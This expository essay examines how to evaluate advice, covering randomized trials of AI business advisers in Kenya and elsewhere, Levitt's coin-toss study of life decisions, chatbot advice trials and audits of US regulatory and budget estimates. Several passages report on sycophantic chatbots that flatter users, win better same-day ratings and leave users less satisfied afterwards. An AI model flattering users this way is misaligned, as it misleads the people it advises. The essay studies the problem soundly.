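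Suppose a new chief executive has already decided to close an unproductive division and hires consultants to make the case to the board. Output per worker rises after the closure, and the study attributes the increase to the consultants. Hiring consultants for this purpose may be common. In a survey by Bijnens and colleagues, 64% of 70 academics and 52% of 37 current or former consultants agreed that consultants mainly help managers push through decisions they already wanted to make. Even if the division would have stayed open without the consultants' support, their contribution would be lending authority to the plan, not knowing more than the client.

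Data on AI use have the same problem. *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on JPMorganChase Institute data from 124,000 small businesses. Regular users made about $47,000 more in their first year, but firms at least eight years old saw no gain. Businesses choose whether to use AI, and an ambitious owner may be more likely both to adopt it and to grow.

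### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by randomly choosing 322 of 640 business owners in Kenya to receive an AI adviser. The owners ran businesses such as food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés, and typically had about a year's experience. The adviser was a WhatsApp assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Owners could ask it anything, and it usually replied with three to five suggestions.

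The other 318 owners received a standard business guide, which hardly any of them used. The researchers provided it partly because owners reported their own revenue and profits. Owners who have just received help may overstate their results to please the researchers, and giving both groups something reduces the difference in this bias between them.

The researchers surveyed the owners three times before the assistant became available and four times in the two months after. They combined revenue and profits into one index, measured in standard deviations.

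| Owners | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval | Approximate change in revenue and profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 | +3% to +4% |
| Below-median performance before the trial | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | −8% |
| Above-median performance before the trial | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 | +15% |

The average effect was not distinguishable from zero, and became −0.01 when the researchers limited the influence of extreme values more strictly. The assistant may still have helped on average, because the top of the interval in the table corresponds to a gain of roughly 10% to 14%, as much as many in-person training programs achieve.

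The evidence of harm to weaker businesses is stronger than the evidence of benefit to stronger ones. After correcting for testing several effects at once, Otis and colleagues report p-values of 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain. The final journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10% and says that stronger businesses "may have benefited" by over 15%.

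### Which suggestions the owners followed

Weak and strong performers asked similar questions and received similar advice. The researchers trained a model to predict an owner's group from the owner's questions, and it was right only 49% of the time. But the two groups acted on different advice. The average owner received nearly 24 suggestions, far too many to carry out in two months.

Weaker performers tended to choose generic suggestions. In the control group, 39% of them mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes to their business, and access to the assistant raised this by about 12 percentage points. Both cost money and reduce profits unless they bring in enough new customers. Stronger performers with the assistant described more specific changes. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' account for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle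 East, mentions an internet café that began renting out gaming accessories and a car wash that began selling cold sodas to waiting customers. The researchers conclude that the assistant helped owners who could tell good suggestions from bad ones.

This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it directly. Random assignment shows that access to the assistant led weaker performers to mention discounts and advertising more often. It doesn't show that those changes caused their losses, because the owners chose which suggestions to follow. For example, an owner who cut prices may already have been losing customers to a rival. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues explained the same results by arguing that struggling owners asked about harder problems, but their later analysis found no meaningful difference in the questions. A trial could test the newer explanation by randomizing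 the assistant's suggestions, much like the experiments with randomly drawn chatbot answers.

The Kenyan results also show the risk of grading advice from its text alone. The trial measured how the assistant and the owner using it performed together. An evaluator who read only the conversations would have given the assistant about the same grade in both groups, even though owners' profits rose in one and fell in the other.

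Human advisers may produce the same split. Otis and colleagues point out that most earlier studies of business training did not report results separately for weak and strong businesses. The Belgian study did, and found larger productivity gains among firms that started out less productive.

### Showing startups how others use AI

Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, found much larger gains in a trial with 515 fast-growing startups, but they did not test AI advice as such. Every startup received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for using them, and technical training. The treatment group also studied cases of companies that had reorganized their work around AI, while the control group attended workshops on general entrepreneurship, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*

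Startups that saw the cases found 44% more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Their demand for outside investment was 39.5% lower.

The gains in revenue were largest in the top tenth of startups. The average therefore depends heavily on about 50 companies, and a few unusual successes in one group can change it substantially. It is also a poor guide to what a typical founder should expect. The program lasted ten weeks, and the startups belonged to an accelerator, a program that supports young companies. Nordqvist (2026), in *Startups given examples of AI workflows found more uses for the technology*, warns against treating the results as a forecast for established businesses.

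The founders made strategic choices with the help of these cases, and the researchers measured revenue, so the trial is good evidence that information about other firms can improve decisions. But the founders decided for themselves how to use that information. If an AI adviser had told each of them which part of the business to rebuild, the results could have been better or worse.

### Newer trials of AI advisers

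Several newer trials come closer to testing AI advice. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a trial in Kampala in which researchers randomly gave half of 332 entrepreneurs a customized language model as a mentor on customers and marketing. They will measure sales and profits through several rounds of surveys, and the trial is due to end in December 2027.

*The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana, 2026) describes the design of a trial in Tanzania with 3,000 business owners and aspiring owners. Four groups receive either an AI assistant they can call on an ordinary phone, recorded lessons, both, or neither. The main outcomes include borrowing, financial knowledge, and confidence in solving business problems. The researchers treat effects on income as exploratory because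 the study is short.

Confidence is a risky proxy for good advice, because an assistant that praised every plan could make owners more confident without improving their businesses. A sycophantic assistant could therefore score well in a trial that measured only confidence. The questions about financial knowledge are a safer measure because they have correct answers.

AI can also select advice that people have written. In *AI for social good*, Marsheck describes a study of new sellers on a Chinese e-commerce site. An AI tool used each seller's performance data to choose training materials, and these sellers earned more revenue than sellers who were not offered training. To find out how much the AI's selection mattered, researchers would need a third group that received similar materials chosen at random.

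### How many businesses a trial needs

Most advice probably changes profits by a few percent, while profits vary much more than that between businesses for other reasons. With n businesses in each of two groups, the difference between the groups' average profits has a standard error of σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation of profits.

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result if the effect is real. For that, δ has to be about 2.8 standard errors, made up of 1.96 to reach the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 as a margin for bad luck. Solving for n gives

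n = 2 × 2.8² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)².

If the standard deviation of profits equals their mean, a 5% gain is 0.05 standard deviations, and a trial needs 16/0.05² = 6,400 businesses in each group to detect it. Profits can vary even more than that. Before the Kenyan trial, the owners' monthly profits averaged 19,550 shillings, with a standard deviation of 23,420, according to the appendix by Otis and colleagues.

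| Gain in profits | Businesses per group if σ equals the mean | Businesses per group with the Kenyan figures |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,400 | 9,200 |
| 10% | 1,600 | 2,300 |
| 20% | 400 | 570 |
| 50% | 64 | 92 |

Researchers can reduce the number of businesses they need by surveying each one several times and adjusting for its earlier profits, as they did in Kenya. If earlier profits explain half of the variation, half as many businesses are enough, but detecting a 5% gain would still take 3,200 per group. Seventeen firms were enough for the Indian trial because the effect was large, the plants were similar, and the consultants measured them continuously. If profits in Kampala vary as they did in Kenya and the researchers make no such adjustments, the new trial there, with 166 entrepreneurs per group, could reliably detect only a gain of about 37% or more.

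Small trials can also overstate the effect of advice. With 320 businesses per group, Kenyan levels of variation and no adjustments, a difference has to exceed about 19% to be statistically significant. If an adviser raises profits by 10%, the trial will either find no significant gain or report one at least almost twice the true effect. Very large estimates from small trials are therefore likely to shrink when someone repeats the study.

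Finding out which businesses benefit takes a still larger sample. Detecting a difference in the adviser's effect between two halves of a sample takes four times as many businesses as detecting an average effect of the same size. Comparing two good advisers is harder still. If one raises profits by 5% and the other by 7%, detecting the difference takes about 40,000 businesses per group. A developer could not run such a trial for every new version of a model, and the results would arrive late. The Kenyan trial took place in 2023, and newer models had replaced GPT-4 by the time the final paper appeared in a journal.

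Online retailers do have samples of this size. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports randomized experiments with millions of users and products on an international shopping platform, which added AI to seven areas such as customer service and advertising. The platform can use such experiments to learn within days whether an AI tool increases sales, but not to learn whether it should expand into another country.

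### Decisions that trials can't reach

To test advice on mergers at the 5% level, researchers would need 12,800 firms that face comparable mergers and are willing to let a lottery decide who gets the adviser. The same need for many comparable cases rules out trials of advice on entering a particular foreign market, restructuring an industry or responding to a military threat. A government could test a job-training program across many towns, but it can't test a decision to leave a trade bloc that way.

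Competition can make a trial's result misleading even when the trial includes enough businesses. Suppose an AI adviser tells half of the food stalls at a bus station to cut their prices, and they take customers from the other half. The trial will show a gain from the advice even if the stalls as a whole earn less than before. If every stall then adopts the adviser, the gain disappears. Otis and colleagues checked for effects of this kind in Kenya and concluded that they did not explain the results. A large company, though, often chooses a strategy in order to take customers from rivals, and those rivals will respond.

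Short trials also favor advice that pays off quickly. Holding more cash or using a second supplier, for example, will slightly reduce profits in most years but may save the business in a crisis. A ten-week trial would probably measure only the lost profit. Researchers could follow the businesses for a decade, but by then the AI adviser they tested would be out of date.

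## Are people better off after following AI advice about their lives?

Each person may face the choice to leave a particular job or partner only once, but many people face similar choices, so researchers can compare groups. They can randomly assign the advice each person receives and let the person decide whether to follow it, which statisticians call an encouragement design. Researchers can't order people to resign or divorce at random. They also can't simply compare people who quit with people who stayed, because the two groups differ in ways that affect their happiness.

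### Deciding by coin toss

In *Heads or Tails* (2020), the economist Steven Levitt used a coin toss in place of an adviser. In January 2013 he launched a website for people struggling with a decision, and publicized it through his Freakonomics podcast and blog, Reddit, the Financial Times and Forbes. Visitors picked a question such as "Should I quit my job?", rated their happiness, and estimated how likely they were to make the change. About 30% also named a friend or relative whom Levitt could survey later. The site then tossed a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making the change within two months, and tails meant leaving things as they were for at least that long.

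People made 22,511 usable coin tosses in about a year, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about ending a relationship. Levitt used ratings from people outside the study to class ten kinds of decision as important, including moving, starting a business and having a child.

Two months after the coin toss, people who got heads were 25 percentage points more likely to have made the change than people who got tails. The difference was 11 points for important decisions and 36 for minor ones, such as going on a diet.

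### Estimating the effect on people who followed the coin

Suppose 200 employees toss a coin about quitting, and 100 get heads and 100 get tails. Each group contains the same mix of people, with happiness measured out of 10:

| Employees in each group | Number | Happiness if they quit | Happiness if they stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would quit either way | 30 | 5 | never seen |
| Would stay either way | 50 | never seen | 8 |
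| Would follow the coin | 20 | 7 | 5 |

In the heads group, 50 people quit and average happiness is 6.9. In the tails group, 30 quit and the average is 6.5. The effect of quitting is the difference in outcomes divided by the difference in uptake:

(6.9 − 6.5) / (0.50 − 0.30) = 2.

The 80 people who would do the same thing either way add equally to both averages. The whole difference therefore comes from the 20 who follow the coin, and quitting raises their happiness from 5 to 7. Directly comparing people who quit with people who stay would make quitting appear to lower happiness, because across both groups those who quit average 5.5 and those who stay average 7.5.

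The answer applies only to people who would follow the coin, so it would not show whether a contented employee should resign. Levitt argues that undecided people are the ones worth studying, since a happy couple can be advised against divorce without an experiment. The formula also assumes that nobody responds to the toss by doing the opposite, and that the toss affects happiness only by changing what people do.

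### What happened after six months

For important decisions, Levitt estimates that making the change raised happiness by 2.2 points on a 10-point scale after six months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 3.4. After two months, the estimate was only 0.6 and not distinguishable from zero. Minor changes had no clear effect at either point. The six-month estimates for individual decisions varied widely and were very uncertain. They were 5.2 points for quitting a job (with an interval from 0.7 to 9.7), 2.7 for ending a relationship, about zero for going back to school, and −0.5 for having a child.

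Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes, though he calls the results "merely suggestive". He goes further in the publisher's press release, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), where he advises people to choose change whenever they cannot decide.

The cautious version is easier to defend. On important decisions, the heads group was only about 0.24 points happier than the tails group, and the formula divides that gap by an uptake difference of 0.112, which multiplies any error in the gap by about nine. If getting heads made people 0.1 points happier by itself, perhaps because a push toward change feels hopeful, the formula would add 0.9 points to the estimated effect. The study could also reliably detect only effects of about 1.8 points or more, so the estimate of 2.2 may be too high, as with small business trials. Levitt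 had 2,874 six-month responses on important decisions and would have needed about 9,600 to detect a one-point gain reliably.

The volunteers were also unusual. Many were Freakonomics fans, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. Levitt accepts that other people would follow a coin less often, but doubts that the sample distorts his estimate of the effect on happiness. He argues that if his volunteers were unusually slow to make overdue changes, they should have been much happier within two months. This argument isn't decisive, because the first months after a breakup can be hard even when the decision was right.

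Many people also never answered the follow-up surveys. Levitt received 13,935 responses after two months and 8,159 after six. The number fell partly because the study ended before some people's second survey. He used reports from friends and relatives to check whether the people who answered differed from those who didn't. On important decisions, 75% of people whose friend or relative said they had followed the coin answered the six-month survey, compared with 68% of those who reportedly hadn't. Levitt estimates that this difference in response rates could explain 25% to 30% of the coin's apparent influence on behavior at six months.

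The happiness result would be less reliable if happy people were especially likely to answer after heads and unhappy people after tails. Levitt found no sign of this, but his six-month check covered only 478 people and could have missed a difference of around 15 percentage points. That matters because the two groups differed in happiness by only 0.24 points.

A coin toss contains no information about anyone's job or partner, so the experiment tested the value of making a change rather than of good advice. If undecided people generally benefit from making a change, a chatbot that encouraged everyone to go ahead would appear to give good advice even if it took no account of their situations.

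### A chatbot as the adviser

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested AI advice on personal problems. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered questions about their situation. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

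Eight groups discussed a problem within their chosen topic. The chatbot's instructions varied in how much they stressed safety, how specific they asked the advice to be, and whether they included the person's background information. The ninth group, the control, talked to the chatbot about a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

Among people who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. The chatbot also made suggestions about hobbies to the control group, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them. People followed advice with serious consequences about as often as trivial advice. Background information raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

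The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep and other aspects of well-being into one score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the control group, who had discussed hobbies, relative to their starting scores. At the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to +0.04, so a lasting benefit even half as large as the initial gap is unlikely. The hobby conversations had lifted people's mood for a while, but by the follow-up both groups were roughly back where they began.

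People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but this was equally true in the control group. It may only show that motivated people both act on suggestions and feel better.

The trial gives good evidence that one conversation about a problem did no more for well-being than one about a hobby. It can't show whether either was better than no conversation, because everyone talked to the chatbot. Two to three weeks is also a short time in which to judge career advice, since someone who took it might still be writing applications. Luettgau and colleagues randomized the topic of conversation and the style of advice, but not the recommendation. If the chatbot encouraged someone to resign, the trial can't show how that person would have fared if encouraged to stay.

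### Comparing recommendations with random ones

A more direct way to test whether advice is useful is to compare it with random recommendations. The Swiss migration authority did this when deciding where refugees should live, as Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*. In about half of 2,000 cases, each a person or a family, software recommended a canton, or Swiss region, based on where it predicted the refugees would find work. In the rest, a random draw picked the recommended canton. Both groups had the same quotas for each canton, so the software could not succeed just by sending more people to places with plenty of jobs. Officials made the final decision without knowing whether a recommendation came from the software or the draw.

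Over three years, adults in the software group spent 2.19 percentage points more of their time in work than the control group, which spent 22.3%. The 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 4.33 points, so the gain could be tiny. Being in the software group raised the chance of placement in the canton the software preferred by 88 percentage points. Dividing 2.19 by 0.88 gives an effect of about 2.49 points for living in that canton. Dividing by 0.88 changes the estimate little because officials usually followed the recommendation, whereas Levitt's volunteers often ignored the coin.

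A chatbot trial could work the same way. If users are undecided, neither option is dangerous, and everyone consents in advance, half could receive the AI's own recommendation and half a random one. If the AI can tell who should leave a job, the users who received its recommendations should do better. The general benefits of change would no longer be credited to a chatbot that always encouraged it.

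Researchers could also estimate the effect of resigning by randomizing the recommendation, as Levitt did. If a chatbot shifted people's behavior by 40 percentage points, rather than the 11 points that Levitt's coin toss did, about 750 responses would be enough to detect a one-point gain in happiness. But random advice would be hard to justify when one option is clearly worse, which is when a knowledgeable adviser could help most.

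### Newer trials on relationships, work and money

Researchers at Google DeepMind asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), they compared a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, one that had survey answers about the user, and one with no personal information. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on personalization. The trial measured regret about sharing personal information, but not about following the advice. It mainly studied how people relate to the AI, so it offers little evidence on whether the relationships they discussed improved.

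Job-search advice can be judged by firmer outcomes, such as reemployment. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (Crépon, Frot and Gaillac, 2026) reports a large randomized experiment with the French public employment service. Digital job-search tools usually encourage people to consider related occupations. The researchers identified a group of pessimistic job seekers whose main problems were low effort and low aspirations, and tested a motivational message for them. The message increased their search effort and the lowest wage they would accept, and improved their reemployment outcomes. This suggests that encouragement can be good advice when researchers have first established what is holding someone back.

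Researchers studying job recommendations can also compare early and later signs of success. Two French field experiments in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) sent job seekers different kinds of recommendations and recorded clicks, applications and hires. A click shows only that a job looks attractive, and the job seeker may have no chance of getting it.

Most of the new evidence on financial advice measures people's beliefs rather than their wealth. Ross, So and Lo (2026), in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, found that chatbots designed to correct financial misconceptions did so durably. Chatbots instructed only to discuss a misconception did no better than leaving people to reflect alone, and undirected conversations could strengthen the misconception. Correct beliefs should help people invest, but measuring the resulting savings could take decades. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) avoids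 that wait by collecting questions that people wrote for a chatbot and applying the resulting advice to simulated lives.

### What to measure, and when

Satisfaction with a decision is easy to measure but can differ from happiness. In Levitt's study, people who made a minor change were more likely to say they had decided correctly, but the change made them no happier. Regret is a similarly weak measure because people compare their lives with an alternative they can only imagine. Someone who has gone through a painful breakup also has a reason to believe it was worth it. Friends and relatives can provide a check. In Levitt's study, they reported about the same difference in happiness between people who had and hadn't made an important change as the people themselves did.

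How long to wait before measuring the results depends on the decision. In the Swiss trial, the two groups had similar employment for the first year, but after three years the share of cases with an adult in work was 5.2 percentage points higher in the software group. A one-year trial would have missed almost all of the benefit. In Levitt's data, dieting showed a gain in happiness after two months, but the gain had mostly disappeared after six. Six months was also too soon to judge the decision to have a child, because a couple who began trying after the coin toss would not yet have a baby.

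People also get used to new circumstances. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long trial in which a chatbot designed to build a relationship with users improved their mood at first. The benefit shrank over repeated sessions, and their longer-term well-being did not improve. If people eventually adapt to almost anything, happiness surveys will show little difference between good and bad advice, so researchers should also record income, health, and whether people still have the job or relationship they chose.

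Major decisions can also change a person's values. Someone who leaves banking to teach may come to care less about money and be glad they left. Had they stayed, they might have come to care more about money and been glad they stayed. Asking people before the decision what they hope to achieve gives researchers a fixed standard, but the person may later reject it for good reasons. It's better to report both how well the outcome meets the person's original goals and how they judge it later than to rely on either alone.

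Longer studies lose more participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI, and only 37% answered again about a year later. If 60% of those who answered such a follow-up said their lives had improved, the share among everyone who started could be from 22% to 85%. Statistical corrections can narrow that range, but they depend on assumptions about why people left. The Swiss researchers largely avoided the problem by using government employment records, which were missing for only about 2.5% of adults after three years.

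### Why a thumbs-up is a poor substitute

Chatbot developers can collect a thumbs-up immediately and at almost no cost. But users usually give it before they have acted on the advice, so it mostly reflects how the conversation felt.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) show that same-day ratings of a chatbot can be misleading. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, some discussed personal matters with a chatbot that affirmed their views, and others with a neutral one. People found the affirming chatbot more helpful, felt better after talking to it, and were more inclined to act on its advice. But over the three weeks, its users were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale). The difference is small and doesn't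 prove that they made worse decisions. Still, a developer who relied on same-day ratings would have picked the affirming chatbot and missed the lower satisfaction among its users.

Mood right after the conversation would have misled a developer in the UK trial too. People who talked about hobbies felt better at that point than people who talked about their problems, but the difference was gone within three weeks. Counting how many users follow the advice is no more reliable, since Luettgau and colleagues found in an exploratory analysis that people were more likely to follow advice from conversations with more flattery.

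Waiting before asking for a rating helps less than one might hope. Levitt's study asked people after two months whether they had decided correctly, and their answers had a correlation of only 0.10 with their happiness after six months. That is very low for a measure meant to stand in for later happiness, even though one decision is only part of a life. A developer could instead ask users after six months how their lives are going, but would still need to compare their answers with those of users randomly given different advice.

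## How accurate have official estimates of policy effects been?

Governments often publish an estimate of what a policy will cost and achieve before adopting it. An evaluator can later compare that estimate with the results, even for policies that can't be randomly assigned, such as a clean-air law or a national health-insurance reform. Since 1981, successive executive orders have required most US regulatory agencies to analyze their most significant rules in advance (Brookings, 2026). The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the budgetary effects of legislation for Congress, published 779 cost estimates in 2025 (CBO, 2026). These estimates are probably the largest record of policy advice that anyone can check.

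### How an audit works

In a retrospective audit, a researcher compares the figures an agency published before a rule took effect with data on what firms later spent and what changed. Auditors often call an estimate accurate if the later figure is within 25% of it.

The later figure is also partly an estimate. As Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) explain in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, a forecaster has to guess what will happen both with and without the rule. An auditor can observe what happened with the rule but must still assume what would have happened without it, which is called the baseline.

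For example, a 1990 law limited sulfur dioxide from US power plants. Forecasters did not foresee about two million tons of reductions that railroad deregulation and other changes would have produced without the law. An auditor who only compared emissions before and after the law would credit it with those reductions.

Sometimes the baseline is little more than a round number. In its report to Congress on regulation, the White House (2005) put the benefits of a 1993 air bag rule at $4 billion a year and the costs at $3 billion, assuming that carmakers would have provided half of the benefits, at half of the cost, without the rule. If they would have provided none, the benefits, costs and net gain would all double.

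### Errors that cancel out

An estimate can be wrong about the cost per unit, such as a factory or a car, or about how many units the rule affects. Suppose an agency expects a rule to cost $100 per unit for 1 million units, but it actually costs $80 per unit for 700,000. Each unit brings $150 in benefits, as forecast.

| | Forecast | Actual | Verdict with a 25% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per unit | $100 | $80 | accurate |
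| Total cost | $100 million | $56 million | overestimated |
| Total benefits | $150 million | $105 million | overestimated |
| Benefits per dollar of cost | 1.50 | 1.88 | just accurate |
| Benefits minus costs | $50 million | $49 million | accurate |

The agency overestimated the total cost by $44 million, $14 million because the price per unit was lower than forecast and $30 million because there were fewer units. The rule was still worth almost exactly what the agency had forecast, although a critic could call the cost estimate badly wrong.

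Estimates for real rules can also get the ratio of benefits to costs right while greatly overstating both. In a 1978 rule on cotton dust in textile mills, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) overestimated the costs about fivefold and the benefits by slightly more, so the White House review counted the ratio as accurate. A 1982 change to the bumper standard saved carmakers money but led to more damage in collisions. The highway safety agency had overestimated both effects by a factor of about two, so the ratio was unchanged, but the net benefit was $8 a car instead of the estimated $15.

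### What audits of regulations found

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared regulators' cost estimates for 28 rules with later studies of those costs. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3. For rules from OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), estimates of the cost per unit were often accurate, and were too high about as often as too low. Much of the error in total cost came from misjudging how large an effect a rule would have, so where regulators overestimated the cost, the benefits may also have been smaller than forecast.

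People also find cheaper ways to comply than regulators expect. In one case that Harrington and colleagues describe, officials estimated that a limit on a toxic chemical would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. Farmers took steps to reduce the damage and had to destroy only three.

The White House review covered benefits as well as costs, for 47 federal rules issued between 1975 and 1996:

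| Estimate before the rule | Benefits | Costs | Benefits relative to costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate within 25% | 18 | 12 | 11 |
| Too high | 19 | 16 | 22 |
| Too low | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Not checked | 8 | 7 | 0 |

The last column treats an unchecked cost or benefit as accurate. If the 15 rules with an unchecked figure are excluded, 15 ratios were too high, 9 were too low and 8 were accurate, so the pattern stays the same.

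Agencies' estimates of benefits were less accurate than the figures suggest, because 12 of the 18 accurate estimates were for pesticide bans. The review counted these as accurate almost by definition, since a ban removes the pesticide. Among the 26 non-pesticide rules checked, agencies overestimated the benefits of 18 and were accurate on only 6.

The two audits reached different conclusions about whether agencies usually overstate the benefits of rules relative to their costs. Harrington and colleagues found benefit-cost ratios that were too high about as often as ones that were too low, while the White House review found more that were too high. The samples share only 15 rules, and the earlier one includes estimates by state and foreign governments. The auditors also interpreted the same facts differently. After the EPA banned the pesticide dinoseb, it allowed peanut farmers to use a cheaper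 substitute. Harrington and colleagues concluded that the EPA had overestimated the cost of the ban, but the White House reviewers concluded that it had underestimated the cost, partly because nobody had counted the crops lost by using a weaker pesticide.

Later audits have had more mixed results. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits across 34 comparisons. According to the Cato Institute's *Presume Much*, 10 of the 22 benefit estimates were too high by at least 25%, 6 were roughly accurate and 6 were too low.

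The EPA also reviewed its own estimates in four case studies, but concluded that these were too few to support broad conclusions (EPA 2014). In several of them, the researchers struggled to separate spending on required pollution control from other investments that firms made at the same time. For example, a paper mill that replaces its bleaching equipment may be complying with a rule and modernizing at once, so the researchers have to decide how much of the cost to attribute to the rule.

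Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. For nearly 70% of the rules, firms complied in ways substantially different from those the EPA had expected. Only a few of the studies provided evidence on a rule's total cost.

### Health insurance and the federal budget

CBO regularly checks its own budget projections. In *The Accuracy of CBO's Budget Projections for Fiscal Year 2025*, CBO (2026) reports that its June 2024 projections underestimated revenue by 6% and spending by 2%, and overestimated the deficit by 0.7% of GDP. Excluding customs duties, the errors were 4% for revenue and 0.3% of GDP for the deficit.

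Before measuring the error in a projection, CBO removes the estimated effects of laws that Congress passed after the projection was made. This is fair, because the projection is not meant to predict new laws. But it means that CBO's measured accuracy depends partly on how accurate those estimates are.

A budget projection describes where spending is heading, while advice about a policy requires an estimate of what the policy will change. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 is a well-documented example. It expanded Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, and subsidized private insurance bought through new marketplaces. In its review of its record on the law, CBO compares two sets of forecasts, which it made with the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, with the results:

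| Forecast made in | Subsidies in 2014 and 2015 | Subsidies in 2016 | People under 65 with insurance in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | 14% too high | 43% too high | 92% |
| May 2013 | 14% too low | 29% too high | 89% |

The subsidies here include federal spending on people who became eligible for Medicaid under the law. The actual share with insurance in 2016 was 90%, so the forecasts of coverage look much better than the forecasts of spending. They look a little worse when measured by the share without insurance, which the first forecast implied would be 8% but was actually 10%, a quarter higher. A critic at the Mercatus Center also argued that official forecasts had overestimated how many people would buy insurance through the marketplaces.

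Between the two forecasts, the Supreme Court made the Medicaid expansion optional for states, so the first forecast was partly for a policy that never took effect. A similar problem arises when a client follows only part of the advice they were given.

None of these figures measures how many people had insurance because of the law. The insured share rose from 83% in 2013 to 90% in 2016, but some people would have gained insurance anyway. CBO says it's impossible to tell which people who already qualified for Medicaid signed up because of the law. When it compared its forecasts with those of other organizations, it had to fill this gap with its own later estimates, which made up 10% of the "outcome" for 2016. CBO had also forecast that the law would reduce the deficit, but it could not check this in its review because many of the effects are mixed in with existing programs and taxes.

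### Which estimates anyone checks

By 2005, the White House's budget office had reviewed 1,119 major rules since 1981. Its audit covered only 47 rules, those that someone had already studied. Researchers tend to study rules where data are available, which is why power plants dominate the work that Fraas and colleagues reviewed. Researchers' interests also affect which rules they study. In the 1999 version of their audit, Harrington and colleagues noted that 8 of their 25 rules used market incentives such as tradable pollution permits, although such rules were a tiny share of all regulation. They suggested that economists may like to study policies they favor.

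Many estimates can't be audited because they contain too few numbers. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* reports that 11 of 30 major rules that the White House reviewed in fiscal 2023 did not quantify either costs or benefits.

Agencies have little reason to look for their own mistakes, and Harrington and colleagues found that independent researchers did most of the detailed audits. Self-audits can still be useful. The highway safety agency's own studies had found some very large errors, including an eightfold overestimate of the benefits of a third brake light. That is some reason to trust the later figures it supplied for six of its eight rules in the White House review, which judged its record the best of any agency.

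Selection can also create errors that look like bias. Suppose an agency considers 100 rules that would each cost $100 million and bring $100 million in benefits. It estimates the benefits at $60 million for half of the rules and $140 million for the other half, so its estimates are right on average. The agency adopts the 50 rules that seem worthwhile, and an audit finds that it overestimated the benefits of every one. Harrington and colleagues describe a similar "winner's curse" in public construction, where planners choose the components that appear cheapest and so tend to pick ones whose costs they have underestimated. Some of the overestimated benefits in the audits may have the same cause. An AI adviser with unbiased estimates would also look too optimistic if decision-makers adopted only its most promising proposals.

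### Who gains from a wrong estimate

An agency that estimates the effects of its own rule is both adviser and decision-maker, and it may want the rule to look good, which would lead it to overestimate benefits and underestimate costs. The audits provide evidence that agencies overestimate benefits, but not that they underestimate costs. Fraas and colleagues list reasons why an agency might overestimate costs, such as protecting a rule from a court challenge. Companies also have much more reason to complain when an estimate of their costs is too low than when it is too high.

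Industry estimates of a rule's cost can be further off than the regulator's. *Ex ante and ex post cost estimates of the Cluster Rule* (Morgan, Pasurka and Shadbegian, 2014) examined a 1998 EPA rule on pollution from paper mills. The EPA had forecast about $1.5 billion in capital costs, which was 30% to 100% too high. Estimates from outside the EPA, including one from an industry research group, ranged from about $2.6 billion to $3 billion. The three researchers worked for the EPA, so they had an interest in the result. Their main data on actual spending came from an industry survey that counted missing answers as zero, which could make the costs look too low.

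A high industry cost estimate can be honest, because firms may not look for cheaper methods until a rule forces them to. But an AI that draws on public comments about a proposed rule will find many detailed cost figures from companies and few from anyone else. If it treats those figures as neutral evidence, its own estimates will be biased toward the companies' view.

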